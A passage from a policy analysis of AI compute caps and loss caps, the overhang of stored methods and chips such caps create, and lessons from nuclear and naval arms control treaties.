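The last column assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute and that, without a cap, the compute in developers' largest runs would keep growing about fivefold a year, the past rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better methods triple effective compute each year, it would grow 15-fold a year without the cap and threefold with it, so capability would rise at about 41% of its uncapped pace (ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41). So a cap that loses its original meaning within a year or two could still slow capability growth by 30% to 70%.

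These figures are rough because the evidence is poor. The International AI Safety Report cites a 2024 study that put the gain at 2 to 6 times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4 to 5 times, with intervals spanning roughly 1 to 10. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI notes that none of the estimates fully captures post-training improvements.

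At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. MIRI measured how little compute later models need to match a level that others have already reached, and some of those later models probably matched it through distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation would help developers under a worldwide cap catch up with the larger models that already exist, but it would not by itself help them surpass those models. The 60-fold rate therefore probably overstates how fast the frontier could advance under the cap.

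A cap might also slow improvements in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. Replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That change and a better balance between parameters and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains in the paper's reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers who couldn't make their runs larger would miss such gains.

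From these results, Epoch AI reports an improvement of 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, close to the bottom of its own range. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks much recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

Governments could try to keep up by lowering the cap. At a tenfold yearly gain, holding capability constant for three years would mean lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft lets anyone own without monitoring could finish a 10²¹ FLOP training run in about 18 hours.

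### What Anthropic's disclosure means for fixed thresholds

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at that figure. If training efficiency has tripled each year, a run of that size can now match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP then, or 10²⁹ FLOP if efficiency has improved tenfold each year.

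A cap at 10²⁶ would have allowed most of a leading company's models in a year of very fast progress. Under a cap at 10²⁷, the loosest that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, most of those models could have used at least ten times as much compute. A trigger at 10²⁶ has the same defect, since it places no duty on a developer that stays under it.

The disclosure is much weaker evidence against a low cap. Anthropic gave no figure for its smallest runs, and a model that took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP may still have taken far more than 10²⁴. The disclosure also concerns individual training runs, so a limit on all the compute a company uses for research would restrict Anthropic more than a limit on each run.

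Even without a treaty, a chip shortage had already shifted some effort from larger pretraining runs to other ways of improving performance. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Following the earlier trend would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

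### Gains that come after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is part of training, so a treaty can count it toward a compute cap, as MIRI's draft does. A cap that counted only pretraining would miss some large gains. Epoch AI lists one study in which individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would, and another that found a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks.

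A limit on training compute doesn't cover the operations that a finished model performs for its users. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators lose two kinds of warning when progress depends less on pretraining. While bigger training runs drove progress, officials could watch who was buying chips and energy, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be. They get neither warning when a model improves by using more computation to answer each question.

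Running AI models is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A training cap would not restrain either trend, and would probably add to the capacity for running models, because companies would run them on the chips they could no longer use for training.

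It is hard to tell how much capability this adds on its own. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, as progress sped up. Progress did not speed up on the one exception, a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that setting.

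A cap also might not push researchers toward better methods at all. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, tentatively argues that it would not, because AI companies were already improving their algorithms as fast as they could and staff who build large training runs can't easily switch to inventing methods. That was a reasonable guess in the GPT-4 era. It is less convincing now that AI systems do part of the research, because a company can use idle chips to run more copies of its models to do research.

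### What builds up under a loss cap

The AI Futures Project has published the best analysis of limiting outputs alone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train any model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and finds three main problems.

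One worry is that companies would keep looking for better pretraining methods under the cap and store what they found. Spies or a careless employee could pass these methods to competitors that had not accepted the cap. If the cap ended or a company broke it, a company with stored methods could return to something near the original trend very quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the same worry to Anthropic.

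Companies could also continue with post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely help build smarter systems despite the cap. If so, the cap might fail even if everyone complied with it.

Finally, companies could manipulate the measure in more ways than Kaplan listed. As Larsen and colleagues point out, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Auditors would notice that at once, but a company could make a less obvious change, such as training a model to give one-in-a-million odds to a token that makes up 1 in every 200. Each such token would contribute a loss of −ln(10⁻⁶) ≈ 13.8, which would add about 13.8 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.07 to the average, enough to make a model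 with a loss of 0.69 look like one with a loss of 0.76.

Auditors could read the training code and data and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They would have more trouble with changes that have an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Larsen and colleagues don't treat the overhang as a special defect of the loss cap, since almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They compare three:

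| Rule | What builds up | What a company could do when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| Loss cap | Training methods that nobody has used at full scale | Start a large run with all of them |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work | Chips that do no capabilities research | Move the chips back to research |
| Waiting period before new models go into use | Finished models | Put them to work immediately |

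Stored methods are probably the worst of the three for a treaty. Inspectors can count chips, and governments could agree to destroy them. Finished models are easy to steal, but they are specific files that a company can guard and inspectors can ask about. A method can exist as a few pages of notes or in a researcher's memory, and nobody can verify that a company no longer has it. But a stored method usually has no effect until someone uses it in a new training run, which gives everyone else some warning.

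Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues would welcome the cap if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Even a temporary delay is useful. They expect that outsiders would notice blatant manipulation and that the industry could then amend the standard. They also think companies could add limits on post-training later, once a standard exists. They consider the risk that a loss cap would crowd out something better, but judge that a real shared standard is most likely worth more.

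They worry less than Pachocki about where to put the line, because they think AI progress should slow down now anyway. This part of their argument won't persuade a government that sees no need to slow down yet.

### A possible overhang at OpenAI

OpenAI's record may contain an example. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

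In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simple explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it applied those improvements and chips within months. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact. It fits OpenAI's own account, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

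The release seems to have been very large. From February to November, the second line falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. Two years of stored research could explain that drop only if OpenAI's methods had been improving much faster than its released models showed. The drop may also be partly an artifact. thezvi mentions that Toby Ord has this concern and that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

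If gw is right, a company can catch up within a year of a stall in pretraining. But OpenAI was free to train during those two years, and its engineers learned from disappointing runs. A company under a strict cap would have less of that experience.

### When an overhang does harm

AI Impacts argues that a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then return to roughly where they would have been without it.

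The table shows a hypothetical case in which dangerous AI is 24 months away at the normal pace. Governments freeze progress for 24 months and then lift the limit completely.

| What happens after the freeze | When dangerous AI arrives | Time spent on the last year's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at the old pace | Month 48 | 12 months |
| Half the lost progress returns at once | Month 36 | 12 months |
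| Developers catch up completely within six months | Month 29 | 2.4 months |

In the first two cases the freeze is a clear gain. In the last, the world gains almost five months in total but loses nearly ten from the final stretch. AI Impacts considers that stretch the most valuable time for safety work, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. Larsen and colleagues likewise count an overhang as harmful on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first.

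AI Impacts doubts that developers could fully catch up after a pause. A developer does a large training run better if it did a somewhat smaller one the year before, and a developer that pauses also loses revenue, investors and staff. Automating research weakens this reasoning, because AI systems could shorten the time developers need to relearn.

How the limit ends is easier to control. It could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's progress frightens a government into repealing it. It could also be designed to end suddenly. If companies may pass a loss cap as soon as they reach a monitoring milestone, they have reason to prepare a large training run for that day. Pachocki would follow the first limit with others, which would keep each jump small if the limits were close together.

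### Whether a package closes the gap

A package of both limits would stop much of the displacement, because developers under the compute cap could no longer use better methods to build models above the capability limit, provided that testers could tell when a model had crossed it. The package would do little about the overhang.

Suppose the training compute that chips could support grows fivefold a year, methods improve threefold a year, and both trends continue while the limits hold. Without limits, effective compute would grow 15² = 225 times in two years. Suppose also that the capability limit works perfectly and stops progress where it stands.

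| Limits in force | Growth in effective compute used over two years | Growth stored for later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap only | 9× | 25× |
| Capability limit only | None | 225× |
| Both | None | 225× |

With both limits in place, developers store as many chips and methods as they would under the capability limit alone. The compute cap adds protection if the capability limit fails. Developers could then use the stored methods but not the stored chips, so effective compute would jump 9-fold instead of 225-fold. That protection is lost if one treaty contains both limits and a quarrel over a capability test ends it, because developers could then use everything at once. Two separate treaties would therefore be safer here than one, even for a government that wants both limits.

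To shrink the overhang, negotiators would have to restrict the research progress and chip growth that create it. Larsen and colleagues would favor the loss cap much more if it came with a limit on progress in pretraining methods, and MIRI's draft restricts such research for a similar reason. If a research limit cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the stored growth in the example would fall from 225 times to 56. Halting chip growth instead would cut it to 9 times, and inspectors can check chips far more easily than ideas.

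If an agreement limited both training compute and capabilities, some of the effort it kept out of building larger and stronger models would go into research, which is harder to inspect than either. Negotiators who insist on both limits because either alone leaves a gap should, by the same reasoning, also insist on a limit on research. But each added limit gives governments another reason to refuse.

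Limiting only one of the two would still help, though the benefits depend on which one governments choose. Under a compute cap, models would keep improving, probably at between a third and three quarters of the old pace, but there would be less pent-up progress to be released suddenly when the cap ends. A capability limit would gain more time while it lasts, if testers can enforce it, but more could go wrong when it ends. Governments that doubt an agreement will last should therefore lean toward the compute cap. They can also plan how to end it, for example by raising the cap by a factor of 2.2 each year for four years. This would release a 25-fold stock of compute more slowly than the fivefold yearly growth that developers had before.

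## What arms control shows about joint and separate limits

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice in the late 1950s, when they began talks on banning nuclear tests. They could ban only the tests they could check, or hold out for a ban on all of them. Each side could detect the other's explosions in the air, under water or in space without entering its territory. But small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet government regarded as cover for spying.

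### The 1963 test ban

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union took four years to settle for the partial ban. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Britain and the United States proposed in April 1959 to begin by banning atmospheric and underwater tests. The Soviet government turned down a similar offer in September 1961 and said it would accept only a complete ban, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections, but the United States wanted more. Khrushchev withdrew the offer in July 1963 and accepted a partial ban, and negotiators then finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

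Waiting did little harm at first, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no full-scale tests for almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests. An earlier partial ban might have kept many of these tests out of the atmosphere, unless the Soviet Union had withdrawn from it.

The partial test ban may also have delayed a full one. Kimball and Boese write that the partial ban eased public pressure by ending the most visible part of the arms race. President Kennedy had won the military's support by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes that the treaty made underground tests routine. Governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it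 has still not entered into force.

But no full ban was on offer in July 1963, when Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. The partial treaty therefore did not sacrifice one at the time, though it probably made a full ban less likely in the decades that followed. Kennedy's promise to the military is the part to avoid with AI. If a government won companies' support for a compute cap by funding research on better training methods, it would be helping to shift AI progress to methods the cap doesn't limit.

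The split between easy and hard limits only partly explains the treaty, since the easy part had been available since 1959. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to it only after the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout had made both eager to ease tensions.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest parallel to a capability limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on July 3, 1974. It forbids underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Yield varies continuously, as capability does, and each government had to estimate the yield of the other's tests from vibrations in the ground.

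Accounts differ on where the number came from. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, a Soviet negotiator's memoir, repeats a former Kissinger aide's account that the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and Nixon then insisted on 150. In both accounts the leaders were bargaining over weapons programs, not over what seismologists could measure. The two delegations had written the rest of the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the number.

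White House staff had considered limiting a test's seismic signal instead of its yield. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned Kissinger in a 1974 memo, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, that the same signal could come from a 5-kiloton explosion in hard rock or a 50-kiloton explosion in soft rock. A country could also muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a cavity. The treaty's drafters instead limited the yield and used the signal as evidence of it. A cap on a benchmark score has the same weakness as a cap on the seismic signal. AI negotiators could forbid an ability and use scores as evidence of it, but they would then have to argue about what the scores proved.

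In 1974 American experts considered their yield estimates accurate to within a factor of 2, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country that wanted at most 1 chance in 40 of appearing to break the limit had to stay at or below 75 kilotons. Combining independent methods reduces the uncertainty. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, then

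combined factor = K^(1/√Z)

The last column of the table follows from the factors that van der Vink and Paine give.

| Way of measuring | Uncertainty factor | Largest test with at most a 1-in-40 chance of measuring above 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| One seismic method | 2.0 | 75 kilotons |
| Two seismic methods | 1.6 | 94 kilotons |
| Three seismic methods | 1.5 | 100 kilotons |
| A sensor cable beside the bomb | 1.3 | 115 kilotons |

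AI testers could shrink the safety margin below a capability ceiling in the same way, by combining tests whose errors are independent. But combining tests reduces only random error, and the worst disputes over the treaty came from a systematic error.

Hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, so a formula based on Nevada tests overstates the size of explosions in colder rock. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

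The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that the Soviet testing record was consistent with compliance. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, and so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way. Van der Vink directed this study, so it is not independent support for the 1993 article. But scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, reached the same conclusion about Soviet compliance.

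The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports skeptics' argument that nobody could verify the 150-kiloton limit when estimates might be off by a factor of 2. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a country could not rely on such errors to hide cheating. A 300-kiloton test had only about 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and repeated cheating would soon have produced a reading far above the limit.

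The treaty contained a remedy for the systematic error. Each side was to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests in each testing area, so that seismologists could correct their formulas. But this exchange would happen only on ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted the measurements. The governments did not exchange the data until 1988. AI negotiators could avoid this deadlock by having both governments test the same openly available models and compare their scores before any limit takes effect.

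*Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the stricter verification rules that finally satisfied the Senate. For tests above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave with a cable near the bomb, and for tests above 35 kilotons it could send inspectors. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. Even the cable measurements could wrongly suggest that a test had exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. In a joint trial in 1988, the cable reportedly put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismologists measured 140.

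The two governments had expected some errors, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but would not count as violations. A capability agreement could include a similar clause. It would protect an honest party from occasional bad readings, but would help little if the other side's measurements were always too high.

The limit also gave both countries a reason to hurry their largest tests, because it did not apply until March 31, 1976. Before the treaty was ready, Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told officials to plan to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons before a limit began. The United States used the time to test warheads two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow. AI developers would have the same reason to hurry to release their strongest models before a capability cap took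 effect.

Van der Vink and Paine blame politics for most of the delay. President Carter set the treaty aside to seek a full test ban, and officials under Reagan and Bush, who opposed a full ban, used doubts about measurement to postpone it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favored ending tests, but Carter's decision shows that better instruments alone would not have brought quick ratification. Uncertainty about measurement still gave opponents an argument they could not have made about a count of missile silos.

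Despite the accusations, both governments said from 1976 that they would observe the limit, and they apparently did in about 500 tests. Keeping the agreement separate probably helped, because Reagan could sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 while his administration was still accusing the Soviet Union of testing violations. But distrust can still spread between separate agreements. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan cited a pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason for ending American observance of the SALT limits on missiles in May 1986.

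### What two treaties left unlimited

The SALT limits had a larger problem, which naval negotiators had faced 50 years earlier. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited both the size and the guns of their largest warships. The official text, from the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1924), limits battleship guns to 16 inches. It also limits each navy's total aircraft carrier tonnage, to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number.

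According to *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books), the Washington treaty effectively stopped new battleships for a decade but put more emphasis on large cruisers. The upper limit on a cruiser became the standard size, and a cruiser race replaced the battleship race, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on GlobalSecurity.org. The United States, Britain and Japan did not close the gap until 1930, when the London treaty capped total cruiser tonnage and allowed them 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively (text held by the National Library of New Zealand).

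Limiting two features of battleships together did not limit cruisers. Similarly, a package that covered compute and capabilities would still leave research on training methods unrestricted. But the treaty was only one cause of the cruiser race. American designers had already spent two years working on 10,000-ton cruisers and had decided that nothing smaller suited the distances of the Pacific. A wider treaty might also have failed, since France accepted a low battleship allowance only after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines.

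Even tonnage needed a definition, as FLOP does. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the 1930 rule, which measures a ship's tonnage when it is ready for war but has no fuel or water on board.

The SALT negotiators limited missile defenses and missile launchers together because a country that faces strong defenses has reason to build more missiles. On May 26, 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on atomicarchive.com, each side would check compliance without entering the other's territory. Each side could use satellites to count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and the agreements did not limit warheads.

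By then engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites a White House letter of June 1972 that credited the United States with about 5,900 warheads on the 1,710 missiles the freeze allowed, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Both countries could therefore add many warheads without exceeding their limits on launchers.

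Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to ban multiple warheads and warned in 1969 that a partial agreement would only redirect the arms race. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead. In 1970 they offered a ban that depended on inspections, expecting the Soviet government to refuse. The growth in warheads was only partly displacement, because the United States had begun flight tests in 1968, before the talks opened, and its leaders deliberately kept the weapon in which they were ahead out of the limits. Kieninger adds that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban.

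The chance to verify a ban on missiles with multiple warheads was also brief. Satellites and radar could have monitored a halt to flight tests, but once a country had tested enough to deploy the warheads, inspectors would have had to look inside its missiles. *SALT Treaties*, an entry on encyclopedia.com, says the chance was lost because the opening of the talks was delayed from 1968 to 1969, which gave the United States time to finish developing the warheads. MIRI makes a similar argument for limiting AI training before dangerous models exist.

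SALT is a good example of negotiating two limits together and then putting them in separate agreements. The launcher freeze was due to expire after five years, but the treaty on missile defenses had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The package at Reykjavik

Missile defenses were also central to the arms control package discussed in 1986. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev went to the Reykjavik summit that October ready to give up intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* notes that the Soviet government still tied this offer to limits on long-range and space weapons. Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the whole package failed.

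They may have been close. Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive show that by October 30 Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research, but the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Soviet Marshal Sergei Akhromeev was still insisting on the package in early February 1987. At the end of that month Gorbachev agreed to settle intermediate-range missiles separately, and on December 8 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating them.

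This is the clearest of the five cases against bundling, because one dispute held up a deal that both governments wanted. Still, the separate treaty was unusually attractive to the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had told aides that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe were like a gun to its head. The package talks probably also helped, since each side learned how much the other would concede and Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, point to another drawback, which is that the Soviet military gave up some of its most advanced weapons, including the Oka missile.

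Settling the easy part separately may have slowed the rest, as in 1963. *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the summits of those years, finds that a backlash against the 1987 treaty among the military in both capitals delayed the agreement on long-range weapons, which the two countries signed in 1991.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the weapons they limited in all five cases. Kennedy had to satisfy generals and laboratory directors, but they worked for the government and had no customers to lose. Private AI companies have investors and a large civilian market, and inspectors would see their secrets. However, a government can compel a company by law, which nobody can do to a rival state.

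Developers outside the agreement could also catch up. France and China did not join the 1963 treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty still greatly reduced fallout. Scher and colleagues expect that an American and Chinese halt on AI without worldwide enforcement would fail once the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

*Rapid change.* The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests in kilotons, a fixed unit of energy. The limit lost some of its military value as missiles became more accurate, but slowly enough that it still mattered when the treaty was ratified 16 years later. Even the two and a half years that SALT took would be long for AI, because better training methods would weaken a compute cap before it took effect. An AI agreement would need a much faster way to revise its limits than the naval powers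 had when they took eight years to cap cruisers.

Test ban negotiators faced the dual-use problem on a small scale. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to create gas storage and to experiment with digging canals. The U.S. State Department's *PNE Treaty* explains that the devices were essentially the same technology as weapons. The U.S. and Soviet governments spent another year and a half on a companion treaty, which set the same 150-kiloton limit for each peaceful explosion and allowed foreign observers at the largest group explosions. Observers were practical because peaceful explosions were rare; Timerbaev counts 124 Soviet ones between 1965 and 1988. Most AI use is civilian and runs on the same chips and models that an agreement would restrict, so negotiators could not leave it to a side treaty.

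Governments knew what a 150-kiloton explosion could do before they banned larger ones. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so negotiators can't measure one or agree on what they would lose by giving it up. The nearest parallels among these cases are multiple warheads in 1969 and Reagan's missile shield in 1986. Both times the American government expected an advantage and refused the limit. Governments have banned some weapons in advance, such as nuclear weapons in orbit under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but neither superpower badly wanted those.

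American leaders who expect to stay ahead in AI are closer to Nixon's position. In June 1972, Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year freeze, even if the Soviet Union deployed multiple-warhead missiles of its own. For much of 1973 and 1974, he tried to get the Soviet Union to limit these missiles, which the White House had earlier refused to ban.
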